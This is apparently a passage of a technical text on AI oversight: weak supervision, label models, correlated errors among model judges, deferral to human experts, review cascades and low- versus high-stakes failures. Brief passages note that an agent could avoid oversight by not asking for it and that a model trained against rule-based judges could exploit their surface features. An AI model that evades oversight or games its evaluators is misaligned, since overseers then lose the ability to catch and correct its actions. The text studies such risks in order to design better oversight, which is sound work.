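A developer who knows how accurate each labeller is can give more weight to the better ones instead of taking a simple majority vote. Measuring accuracy normally takes expert labels, but with at least three labellers, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree with each other. This works for people, model judges and simple rules, but it can fail badly when the labellers make the same mistakes.

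### Accuracy from agreement alone

As before, a label is +1 for a sound output and −1 for a defective one. Assume that sound and defective outputs are equally common, that each source is equally accurate on both, and that sources make errors independently. Let a be the share of a source's labels that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a is 0 for a source that guesses at random and 1 for one that is always right.

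A label multiplied by the true value is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong, so this product averages a. When two sources' labels are multiplied together, the true value cancels out because its square is 1. Therefore

m₁₂ = a₁ × a₂,

where m₁₂ is the average product of the two sources' labels. The developer can observe this number, since it is how often the two agree minus how often they disagree.

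Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, so the developer would have to assume that both are equally accurate. A third source gives three equations, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve directly:

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃).

For example, if three labellers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their values of a are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The developer doesn't know these accuracies, but sees the first two labellers agree 59% of the time, the first and third 63.5%, and the second and third 77%, which makes the average products 0.18, 0.27 and 0.54. For the third labeller, the formula gives √(0.27 × 0.54 / 0.18) = 0.9, or 95% accuracy.

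The best weight for a labeller who is right with probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). If three labellers have weights of 0.6, 1.4 and 2.9, the third outvotes the other two combined.

Labellers who were right only 35%, 20% and 5% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three, so the developer has to assume the sources are generally better than guessing. With more than three sources, Fu and colleagues solve the equations for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median of the results.

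### Dawid and Skene's method

The simple formula is unreliable when defects are rare. In the running example, three rules that pass every output would always agree, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100%. They would be right 98% of the time but would miss every defect. The developer needs to know separately how often each source flags defective outputs and how often it flags sound ones.

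The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated the errors in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Three sources that each flag or pass an output can produce eight patterns of votes. The frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns: the defect rate and two error rates for each source.

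Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation, which they call "slow but sure", to find the values that make the observed votes most probable. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a crowdsourcing tool, gives both steps.

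The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate the chance that each output is defective. In the running example, one flag from the model judge raises this chance from 2% to 25%. With three equally accurate judges making independent errors, three flags give 99%, two flags and a pass give 52%, and one flag and two passes give 1.4%.

The maximisation step uses these chances to recalculate the error rates. An output with a 52% chance of being defective counts as 0.52 of a defective output and 0.48 of a sound one. A judge's new recall is the sum of these chances over the outputs it flagged, divided by their sum over all outputs. The new defect rate is the average chance over all outputs.

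### Labelling functions

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea from people to short programs. An expert writes labelling functions, which are rules that each label some examples and abstain on the rest. For instance, a rule for finding side effects in medical papers might label an example "yes" if the word "causes" appears between a drug and a disease. Otherwise it abstains, because the word's absence is little evidence either way.

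A label model then estimates each function's accuracy from where the functions agree and disagree, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, and gives every example a probability instead of a firm label. The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on these probabilities. If an example has an 84% chance of being positive, its training loss is 84% of the loss for a positive label plus 16% of the loss for a negative label.

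Ratner and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of functions, the classifier's error can fall as fast with additional unlabelled examples as it normally does with labelled ones. But the proof assumes that the label model describes the votes correctly and that, once the votes are known, the classifier's other inputs don't help to predict the true label.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this approach into a complete system. The table shows its results on four tasks that involve extracting facts from text. Results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. The baseline labels the text using an existing database or, for health records, existing text-matching rules.

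| Task | Baseline | Label model | Final classifier | Classifier trained on hand labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical reactions | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in health records | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing disease | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The final classifier usually did better than the label model because it could handle examples on which every function abstained. For example, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence that described myasthenia gravis "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the classifier correctly identified a causal link.

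Snorkel's developers also tested whether writing rules is a better use of time than labelling. Fourteen biomedical researchers spent a day learning the system and writing rules for the married-couples task. Their models averaged an F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of crowdworkers' labels. Seven hours produces about 2,500 labels at ten seconds each, but fewer than four at 109 minutes each, so rules could save much more time on expert work, if experts can write them.

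Language models can also serve as labelling functions. To find erosion channels, *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) combined the answers of several models that read images. The label model did slightly worse than the best of these models, but a classifier trained on its output beat all of them by more than five percentage points.

### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

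Label models usually assume that sources make errors independently, so they take frequent agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose two model judges from the same family and one unrelated rule are each right 80% of the time on balanced data, and only the two judges share mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average product is

a² + ρ(1 − a²)

instead of a². The table shows the accuracies that the three-source formula would report.

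| Correlation between the judges' errors | Estimated accuracy of each judge | Estimated accuracy of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.56 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 68% |

The judges appear more accurate than they are, and the independent rule appears less accurate because it disagrees with them. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten labeling functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent rates the five identical functions as 100% accurate and the five good ones as 50% accurate.

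Snorkel can look for dependent functions and account for the dependence. With all 125 functions from the user study combined, this raised the label model's F1 to 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions alone. This method works well for rules that are obvious variations of each other, but model judges can share mistakes in less obvious ways.

### How many independent judges are in a panel

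If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

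The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%.

Some of these apparent errors may come from questions on which people disagree. But even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families.

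Newer models can be more accurate and still share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that the three models reached on their own.

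Adding a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher reasoning settings. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human grading.

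Shared errors are especially harmful when one model judges another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own provider.

It may be better to combine different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding errors in database-query benchmarks, uses labelling functions based on several categories of evidence. Votes from functions in different categories had an average correlation of only 0.08. Low correlation can mean that the sources are poor, since accurate sources often agree. But removing one category reduced F1 by up to 4.4 points, which suggests that the functions contributed different information.

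### What a few expert labels reveal

A small random sample of expert labels can expose inflated accuracy estimates. In the example with two related judges and a rule, 100 labels would measure each judge's accuracy at about 80%, with a standard error of four percentage points, which is enough to cast serious doubt on an estimate of 92%. Measuring shared errors takes somewhat more labels. In Kohli's experiment, the estimated number of independent judges stabilized after about 200 questions.

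The developer can find some problems even faster by checking outputs on which all the sources agree. Suppose the model judge in the running example has two exact copies. A developer who treats the three judges as independent and equally accurate will think an output with three flags has a 99% chance of being defective, but the true chance is still 25%. If an expert checks ten of these outputs, they will probably find two or three defects instead of the expected ten.

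Defects that all three judges miss are much harder to find. There are 400 of them among 93,500 outputs, so an expert who checked 200 of those outputs at random would find fewer than one on average.

Expert labels can also replace agreement between labeling functions as the basis for estimating each function's accuracy. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) fits its label model to a small set of human labels, and estimates that this takes hundreds to thousands of them. However, the model still assumes that the functions are independent, so it can count shared evidence twice even when expert labels reveal each function's accuracy.

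Hossain and colleagues use trusted labels to choose the voting rule. One of their rules gives less weight to agreement between judges with correlated errors, while another looks for support from outside a group of judges that tend to fail together. Neither is best in every case. On eight factuality datasets, a selector given 100 human labels per dataset chose a plain majority vote every time, so the labels were useful as a check but didn't justify a more complicated rule.

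### Turning a model judge into programs

Writing labelling functions takes people a lot of work, and *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) considers giving that job to language models. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, use this approach to replace a model judge with programs. For their system, PAJAMA, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs based on ten sets of criteria, such as logical coherence. Each program scores two answers and votes for the better one, or abstains if the scores are close. The researchers used 500 labelled comparisons to set the thresholds, select the best programs and train a label model to combine their votes.

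Committees of fewer than 20 programs were right 78% of the time on average across five datasets. They matched the accuracy of a language model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. The strongest judge tested, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, was right 86% of the time.

The programs can also label training data cheaply. Writing them cost $7.21 for one dataset, while having GPT-4 label 20,000 comparisons would cost an estimated $364. A reward model trained on the programs' labels was less accurate on that dataset, at 92% compared with 97%. It was more accurate on RewardBench, at 56% compared with 52%, but neither model transferred well, since guessing would score 50%. The $7.21 excludes the cost of the 500 labelled comparisons, which would be $100,000 if each needed a $200 expert review.

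Because the programs are readable, developers can find and fix some of their faults. Swapping the order of two answers never changed the programs' verdicts, as it commonly does with model judges. But adding formatting such as bullet points or emojis changed the verdict in 23% of tests. A coding agent reduced this to 14% by editing the programs, although the answers with added formatting then won slightly more often overall. A language model trained against such programs could probably learn to exploit the surface features they measure.

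### Writing rules or labelling a thousand examples

Even good labelling rules are unnecessary if a few correct labels work as well. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that training on just 50 correct labels could match or beat some methods based on labelling functions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the standard tests were too easy, so they compared the two approaches on both old and new tasks.

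One study measured how many correct labels a model needed to match one that also had labelling functions. On four of six older benchmarks, it needed fewer than 200. On two harder tasks, sorting banking questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, it needed more than 1,000. On a third, finding unfair terms in online contracts, it still fell short with all 200 available labels. A law graduate student wrote the functions for that task using only 24 labelled examples.

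The models that used labelling functions often did best when trained on the functions' labels first and the correct labels afterwards. This order also worked for Mallen and Belrose. Zhang and colleagues combined the functions' votes by simple majority because more complicated methods didn't consistently do better.

Their classifiers were small by current standards. Larger models may need fewer correct labels, as they did in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, which would make labelling functions less useful. But if a label costs $200, even 200 labels cost $40,000, which could instead pay an expert to write rules for several weeks. A rule can easily check whether a contract contains a particular clause. Checking whether a legal memo omits an important argument would probably take a model judge, and adding more judges would help only if at least one of them detected the omission.

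## Deciding when a model's judgment goes to a person

When no cheap label is good enough for an output, the developer can pass the output to a person, which is called deferral. Deferral makes good use of expert time only if the developer can tell in advance which outputs the person would judge better than the model would.

### Chow's rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the problem back to Chow, who in 1970 studied systems that can decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer if

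p ≥ 1 − c

and pass the case on otherwise. In the earlier shipping example, where a defect cost $5,000 and a review cost $200, c is 0.04, which gives the same 4% threshold for review as before.

This rule is weak because it uses the same c for every case, as if the person were equally reliable on all of them. Suppose a model judge has a 70% chance of being right about a clause governed by foreign law and an 85% chance on a clause about local court practice. The lawyer on duty has a 65% chance on the first and a 95% chance on the second. Chow's rule would send the foreign clause first because the model's confidence is lower there, but the lawyer is less likely than the model to get it right. The lawyer's time is better spent on the local clause, where review raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

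### Learning where the person is better

In learning to defer, a system learns from the person's past decisions as well as from correct answers. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed an early version in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Mozannar and Sontag express the errors of the model and the person as a single loss. For a case x with correct answer y, let h be the model's answer and m the person's. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is the average of

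(1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y],

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest if the model gives its most probable answer whenever it keeps a case, and defers whenever

P(person is right, given x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right, given x).

The person may have information the model doesn't. A doctor can examine the patient, for example, but the system has to decide whether to call the doctor without the examination results.

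Reviewers also cost money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each expert to the expected cost of that expert's errors, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest total. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time on some type of case. A general reviewer is wrong 15% of the time and charges $20 per case, while a specialist is wrong 5% of the time and charges $200. If a mistake costs $1,000, the expected totals are $300 for the model, $170 for the general reviewer and $250 for the specialist, so the general reviewer is the best choice. If a mistake costs $5,000, the totals are $1,500, $770 and $450, so the specialist is the best choice.

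Training the model and the deferral rule together can work better than training them separately. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases that a simple model can't learn at the same time. In a similar hypothetical case, half the cases are contracts and half are invoices, and an expert is always right about contracts but only 60% accurate on invoices. A small model can learn to judge both with 80% accuracy, or it can reach 95% on invoices and guess on contracts, with 50% accuracy. On its own, the first version is better, at 80% overall compared with 72.5%. But if the expert takes the contracts, the combined accuracy is 90% with the first version and 97.5% with the second.

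The joint loss is hard to minimise directly because each error is either 0 or 1, with nothing in between for training to follow. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train the model to minimise

−log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer),

where p(y) and p(defer) are the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer and to deferring. If the person was wrong about an example, the model improves its score only by giving the correct answer more probability. If the person was right, giving more probability to deferring helps too. Suppose the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 90% chance. After ideal training, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and deferring 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so it defers.

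This works if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. With a more limited model, training can miss a perfect combination of model and person even when one exists. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes this problem and proposes losses that avoid it.

A developer who already has a model judge usually can't retrain it around a particular expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this the two-stage case, in which the model is fixed and the developer learns only the deferral rule. To learn the rule, the developer needs examples that the judge, the expert and some more reliable source have all labelled. If the expert is the most reliable source available, the developer could use a panel of experts to estimate how often one of them is wrong. The developer should choose some of these examples at random, because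 an expert who sees only deferred cases provides no evidence about the rest.

### People and a model checking facts

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on the realistic task of checking whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers to real users and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct label for each.

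The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. The human raters were 475 crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking skill.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for the majority of about five and a half ratings per sentence. But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less on the same sentences, so the averages alone don't justify leaving people out altogether.

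The researchers therefore used the human majority wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. This applied to 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

| Method | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 using evidence it found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

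Deferral raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so this figure is probably a little high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Even with deferral, about 205 sentences had the wrong verdict, and the AI had been confident on about 125 of them. Better human raters can't correct those 125 errors under this rule, because they never see the sentences.

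### Showing reviewers the AI's evidence

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. They compared an unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% without help and 73.3% when people saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

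Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, resulted in 64.9% accuracy, not significantly different from no help.

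The researchers repeated the evidence-only test with a larger group to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the 91.3% in the table. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice rather than evidence.

A third round of tests supports this explanation. By then, individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Deferring to unassisted people now gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding evidence gave 90.5%, a difference too small to matter. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A deferral rule therefore needs fresh measurements as the reviewers improve, just as a reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes.

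The approach also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The AI rater's agreement with itself worked well as a measure of confidence, but asking a model how sure it is can work badly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions with short, checkable answers. GPT-5 answered 25.3% of them correctly, and its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 50 percentage points. A threshold on stated confidence would have left many wrong answers without human review.

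Deferral can be based on the expected benefit of a human label instead of the model's confidence. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI preference labels, and used these predictions to decide which comparisons people should label. The selected mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI labels usually hurt, but they did not choose which comparisons would benefit most from a human label.

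Some of the Google DeepMind researchers have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that will first try to build better judges by combining people and AI.

### When there are too many cases to review

Chow's rule and the joint loss assume that a person can review every case the system sends. In the running example, the model judge flags 6,500 outputs, but the budget covers only 1,000 expert labels. To have experts review the most valuable ones first, the developer needs a numerical score from the judge, because a flag alone can't rank them.

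If the reviewers have to look at everything the system sends, the quality of their reviews may fall. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for an AI coding agent whose riskier actions need human approval. Turan wrote a set of 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying code, and labelled each one as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A combination of rules and a language model scored the risk of each action. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

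max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
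| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, the safest policy is to review an intermediate number of actions, because reviewing fewer lets more dangerous ones go ahead unchecked, while reviewing more tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how quickly real reviewers tire or where the safest point would be for them. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and two-thirds of them were dangerous by Turan's labels. Real agents probably take far more safe actions, in which case false alarms would use much more of the reviewer's attention.

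Fatigue should be easier to manage when experts label training data than when they approve an agent's actions, because training outputs can usually wait until the next day. A developer can also measure fatigue by mixing in outputs with known defects and checking whether experts miss more of them late in a session.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

An AI agent can also learn to request oversight itself. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person chooses to oversee.

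Overman and Bayati prove that when an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting at a given step, the person is never worse off, provided two conditions hold. The first is that a single shared quantity, called a potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. The second, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. When the agent gains by acting without asking, the potential rises by the same amount, and the person gains that amount plus any benefit from being interrupted less.

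The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the two can avoid unsafe actions, some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight, and neither can reduce the small penalties further by changing only its own strategy without making an unsafe action possible.

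In one experiment, an agent overseen by a simulated person had to cross a grid containing lava that was absent during its original training. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore later steps and assume that oversight always prevents harm, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. This is Chow's rule with a very small penalty for asking. After learning the game, the agent and the simulated person avoided the lava completely, and each intervened on about 28% of steps.

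In a second experiment, a language model played the person in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On held-out tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. These results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but real people may get tired, overlook a danger or have different priorities.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent's and the person's rewards differ. If each one's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the person could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking at one step. Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that limit is 40, nearly as large as the penalty for an unsafe action in the grid experiment. An agent could also avoid oversight by not asking.

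### Filtering in stages

A developer can save more expert time by adding cheaper human reviewers between the model judge and the experts. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the cheapest reviewer sees every output, and each later reviewer sees only what the previous one passes on.

Suppose crowdworkers review every output the judge flags in the running example, and they flag 80% of the defective ones and 10% of the sound ones.

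| Stage | Outputs | Defective outputs | Share defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All outputs | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the judge | 6,500 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Also flagged by the crowd | 1,770 | 1,280 | 72% |
| Checked by experts | 1,000 | 723 | 72% |

If a crowd screens the flagged outputs first, experts find about 723 defects in 1,000 checks, compared with 246 without the crowd. The crowd would need to review about 3,700 of the flagged outputs to supply those 1,000. Without the crowd, experts would need about 2,900 checks to find 723 defects, so the crowd stage saves about 1,900 expert checks. It is therefore worth using if a crowd label costs less than about half as much as an expert label.

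The disadvantage is that the judge misses 400 defects and the crowd rejects another 320. No expert would see these 720 defects, 36% of the total, even if the budget covered checking all 1,770 remaining outputs.

A judge that flags more outputs would miss fewer defects but leave more work for the later stages. Suppose it flagged 95% of defective outputs and 20% of sound ones. After the crowd stage, 3,480 outputs would remain, including 1,520 defects. The share of defects that never reach experts would fall from 36% to 24%, but 1,000 expert checks would find only 437 defects. The judge that flags fewer outputs is better if experts can do only 1,000 checks, and this one is better if they can check everything that remains.

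### When the stages make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the crowd's errors are independent of the judge's. If some sound outputs look suspicious to both, the crowd will remove fewer false alarms. If the crowd flags half of the judge's 4,900 false alarms instead of a tenth, the experts will receive 3,730 outputs and find only 343 defects in 1,000 checks.

Shared misses have the opposite effect and can reduce the number of defects a cascade loses. If the crowd would miss exactly the same 400 defects as the judge, it will forward all 1,600 that the judge flags, and the cascade will lose only 20% of defects. If the crowd would miss 400 different ones, the cascade will lose 40%. However, a crowd that misses the same defects as the judge would be useless for finding what the judge missed.

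The developer can measure these losses by sending experts a random sample of the outputs that each stage rejects. The crowd rejects 4,730 outputs, of which 6.8% are defective. A sample of 100 would contain about seven defects, which gives an estimated total of about 320, with a standard error of about 120. If these 100 labels came from the experts' main queue, the experts would find about 65 fewer defects overall, but the developer would learn whether the crowd is discarding too many defects.

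The model judge misses more defects than crowd workers do, but defects are so rare among the outputs it passes that a random sample of 100 would probably contain none.

### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used a cascade to select good questions rather than to find defects. Contributors, mostly academics and researchers, first submitted each question to several leading language models. A question went to human review only if the models failed to answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than chance.

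| Stage | Number remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts to submit a question | More than 70,000 |
| Questions the models failed | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

All the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and reviewers helped contributors improve their questions. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved questions for the final set and kept some of them for a private test. Because of the automatic check, people reviewed fewer than one in five of the original attempts, although some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

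The models sometimes guess correctly, so the first stage must have rejected some good questions. This did little harm because the organisers needed only a few thousand good questions, not all of them. A developer searching for dangerous outputs, or an AI company that uses a similar cascade to monitor its own agents, must be more careful about what the early stages reject.

The automatic check also let through questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answered such a question correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of submitted questions had wrong official answers and all of them passed the check, while 15% of the others passed. About 19% of all questions would pass, close to the actual share, and 26% of those would have wrong answers. A filter for difficulty can therefore send expert reviewers a much higher share of flawed questions than contributors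 submitted.

Later audits found errors in the published exam that expert review had missed. The organisers also asked the public to report problems. According to Scale AI, they initially approved 2,700 public questions, then reduced the set to 2,500 in response to community feedback and by removing questions whose answers were easy to find online.

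## Finding rare and high-stakes failures

Random checks work reasonably well when 2% of outputs are defective, but they rarely catch a failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and a single such failure may be unacceptable. Developers can instead have experts review the outputs that could do the most harm, search for inputs that cause failures, or estimate the failure rate from related events that are easier to observe.

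### What a clean sample proves

If one output in 100,000 fails, the chance that 1,000 random checks include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. The experts will almost certainly find nothing, and the developer then has to decide what that result means. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any rate that would have made a clean sample less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

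(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a thousand clean checks show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the actual rate in this example. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean checks. At 109 minutes each, they would take one person about 270 years of full-time work.

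### When average performance is enough

Christiano argues that only average performance matters for low-stakes decisions, because developers can train the system on the decisions that come up in practice instead of anticipating every difficult one. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but the developers keep collecting data and retraining it. If no single decision matters much, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little total harm.

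To make this precise, let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one of them can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given one. Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million decisions is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit for a million decisions would be $100 trillion. A limit that high offers no protection, because the system might learn from its first catastrophe only after the damage had occurred.

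The mathematical guarantee behind √T applies to convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

He offers the low-stakes case as an easier problem to solve first and doesn't claim that it describes the world. Even the low-stakes case can be dangerous. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks serious. Retraining doesn't help if the evaluators keep approving those changes.

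One reader objected that assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano thinks the assumption covers only the problem the developer starts with, so a method that creates new high-stakes risks must also address them. The same reader pointed out that generalising to new situations now depends largely on the training signal. Experts therefore have to judge unfamiliar outputs correctly, even if the model is allowed to make mistakes at first.

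It is also hard to say what counts as one decision. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless on its own. A developer could treat each precondition as a small harm, but the experts would then have to recognise that harm. Computer programs raise a similar problem, since one wrong character can crash a program even if nearly every character is correct.

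Still, the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes failures is useful, partly because developers can turn some high-stakes failures into low-stakes ones. Backups make a deleted file a low-stakes failure, and spending limits cap the loss from a bad purchase. Faster reviews shorten the delay before retraining. These measures may take less effort than trying to prove that a failure almost never happens.

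### Weighting by severity

Experts should concentrate on failures that would do far more damage than others. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. A mistake usually costs $100, but it costs $100,000 if it occurs in one of the 1,000 actions that are irreversible.

If experts check 1,000 random actions before they take effect, they will stop about ten mistakes and save about $11,000 on average. If they check the 1,000 irreversible actions instead, they will still stop about ten mistakes but save about $1 million. When mistakes are not equally likely, the developer can rank outputs by the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost.

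To estimate total harm as well, the developer can select outputs at random, giving those with larger potential losses a higher chance of selection. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample by monetary size.

But this approach requires estimating the possible damage before anyone has reviewed the output. A harmful action that looks harmless will get a low weight, so the developer should still check some outputs with low estimated severity.

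### Searching for failures

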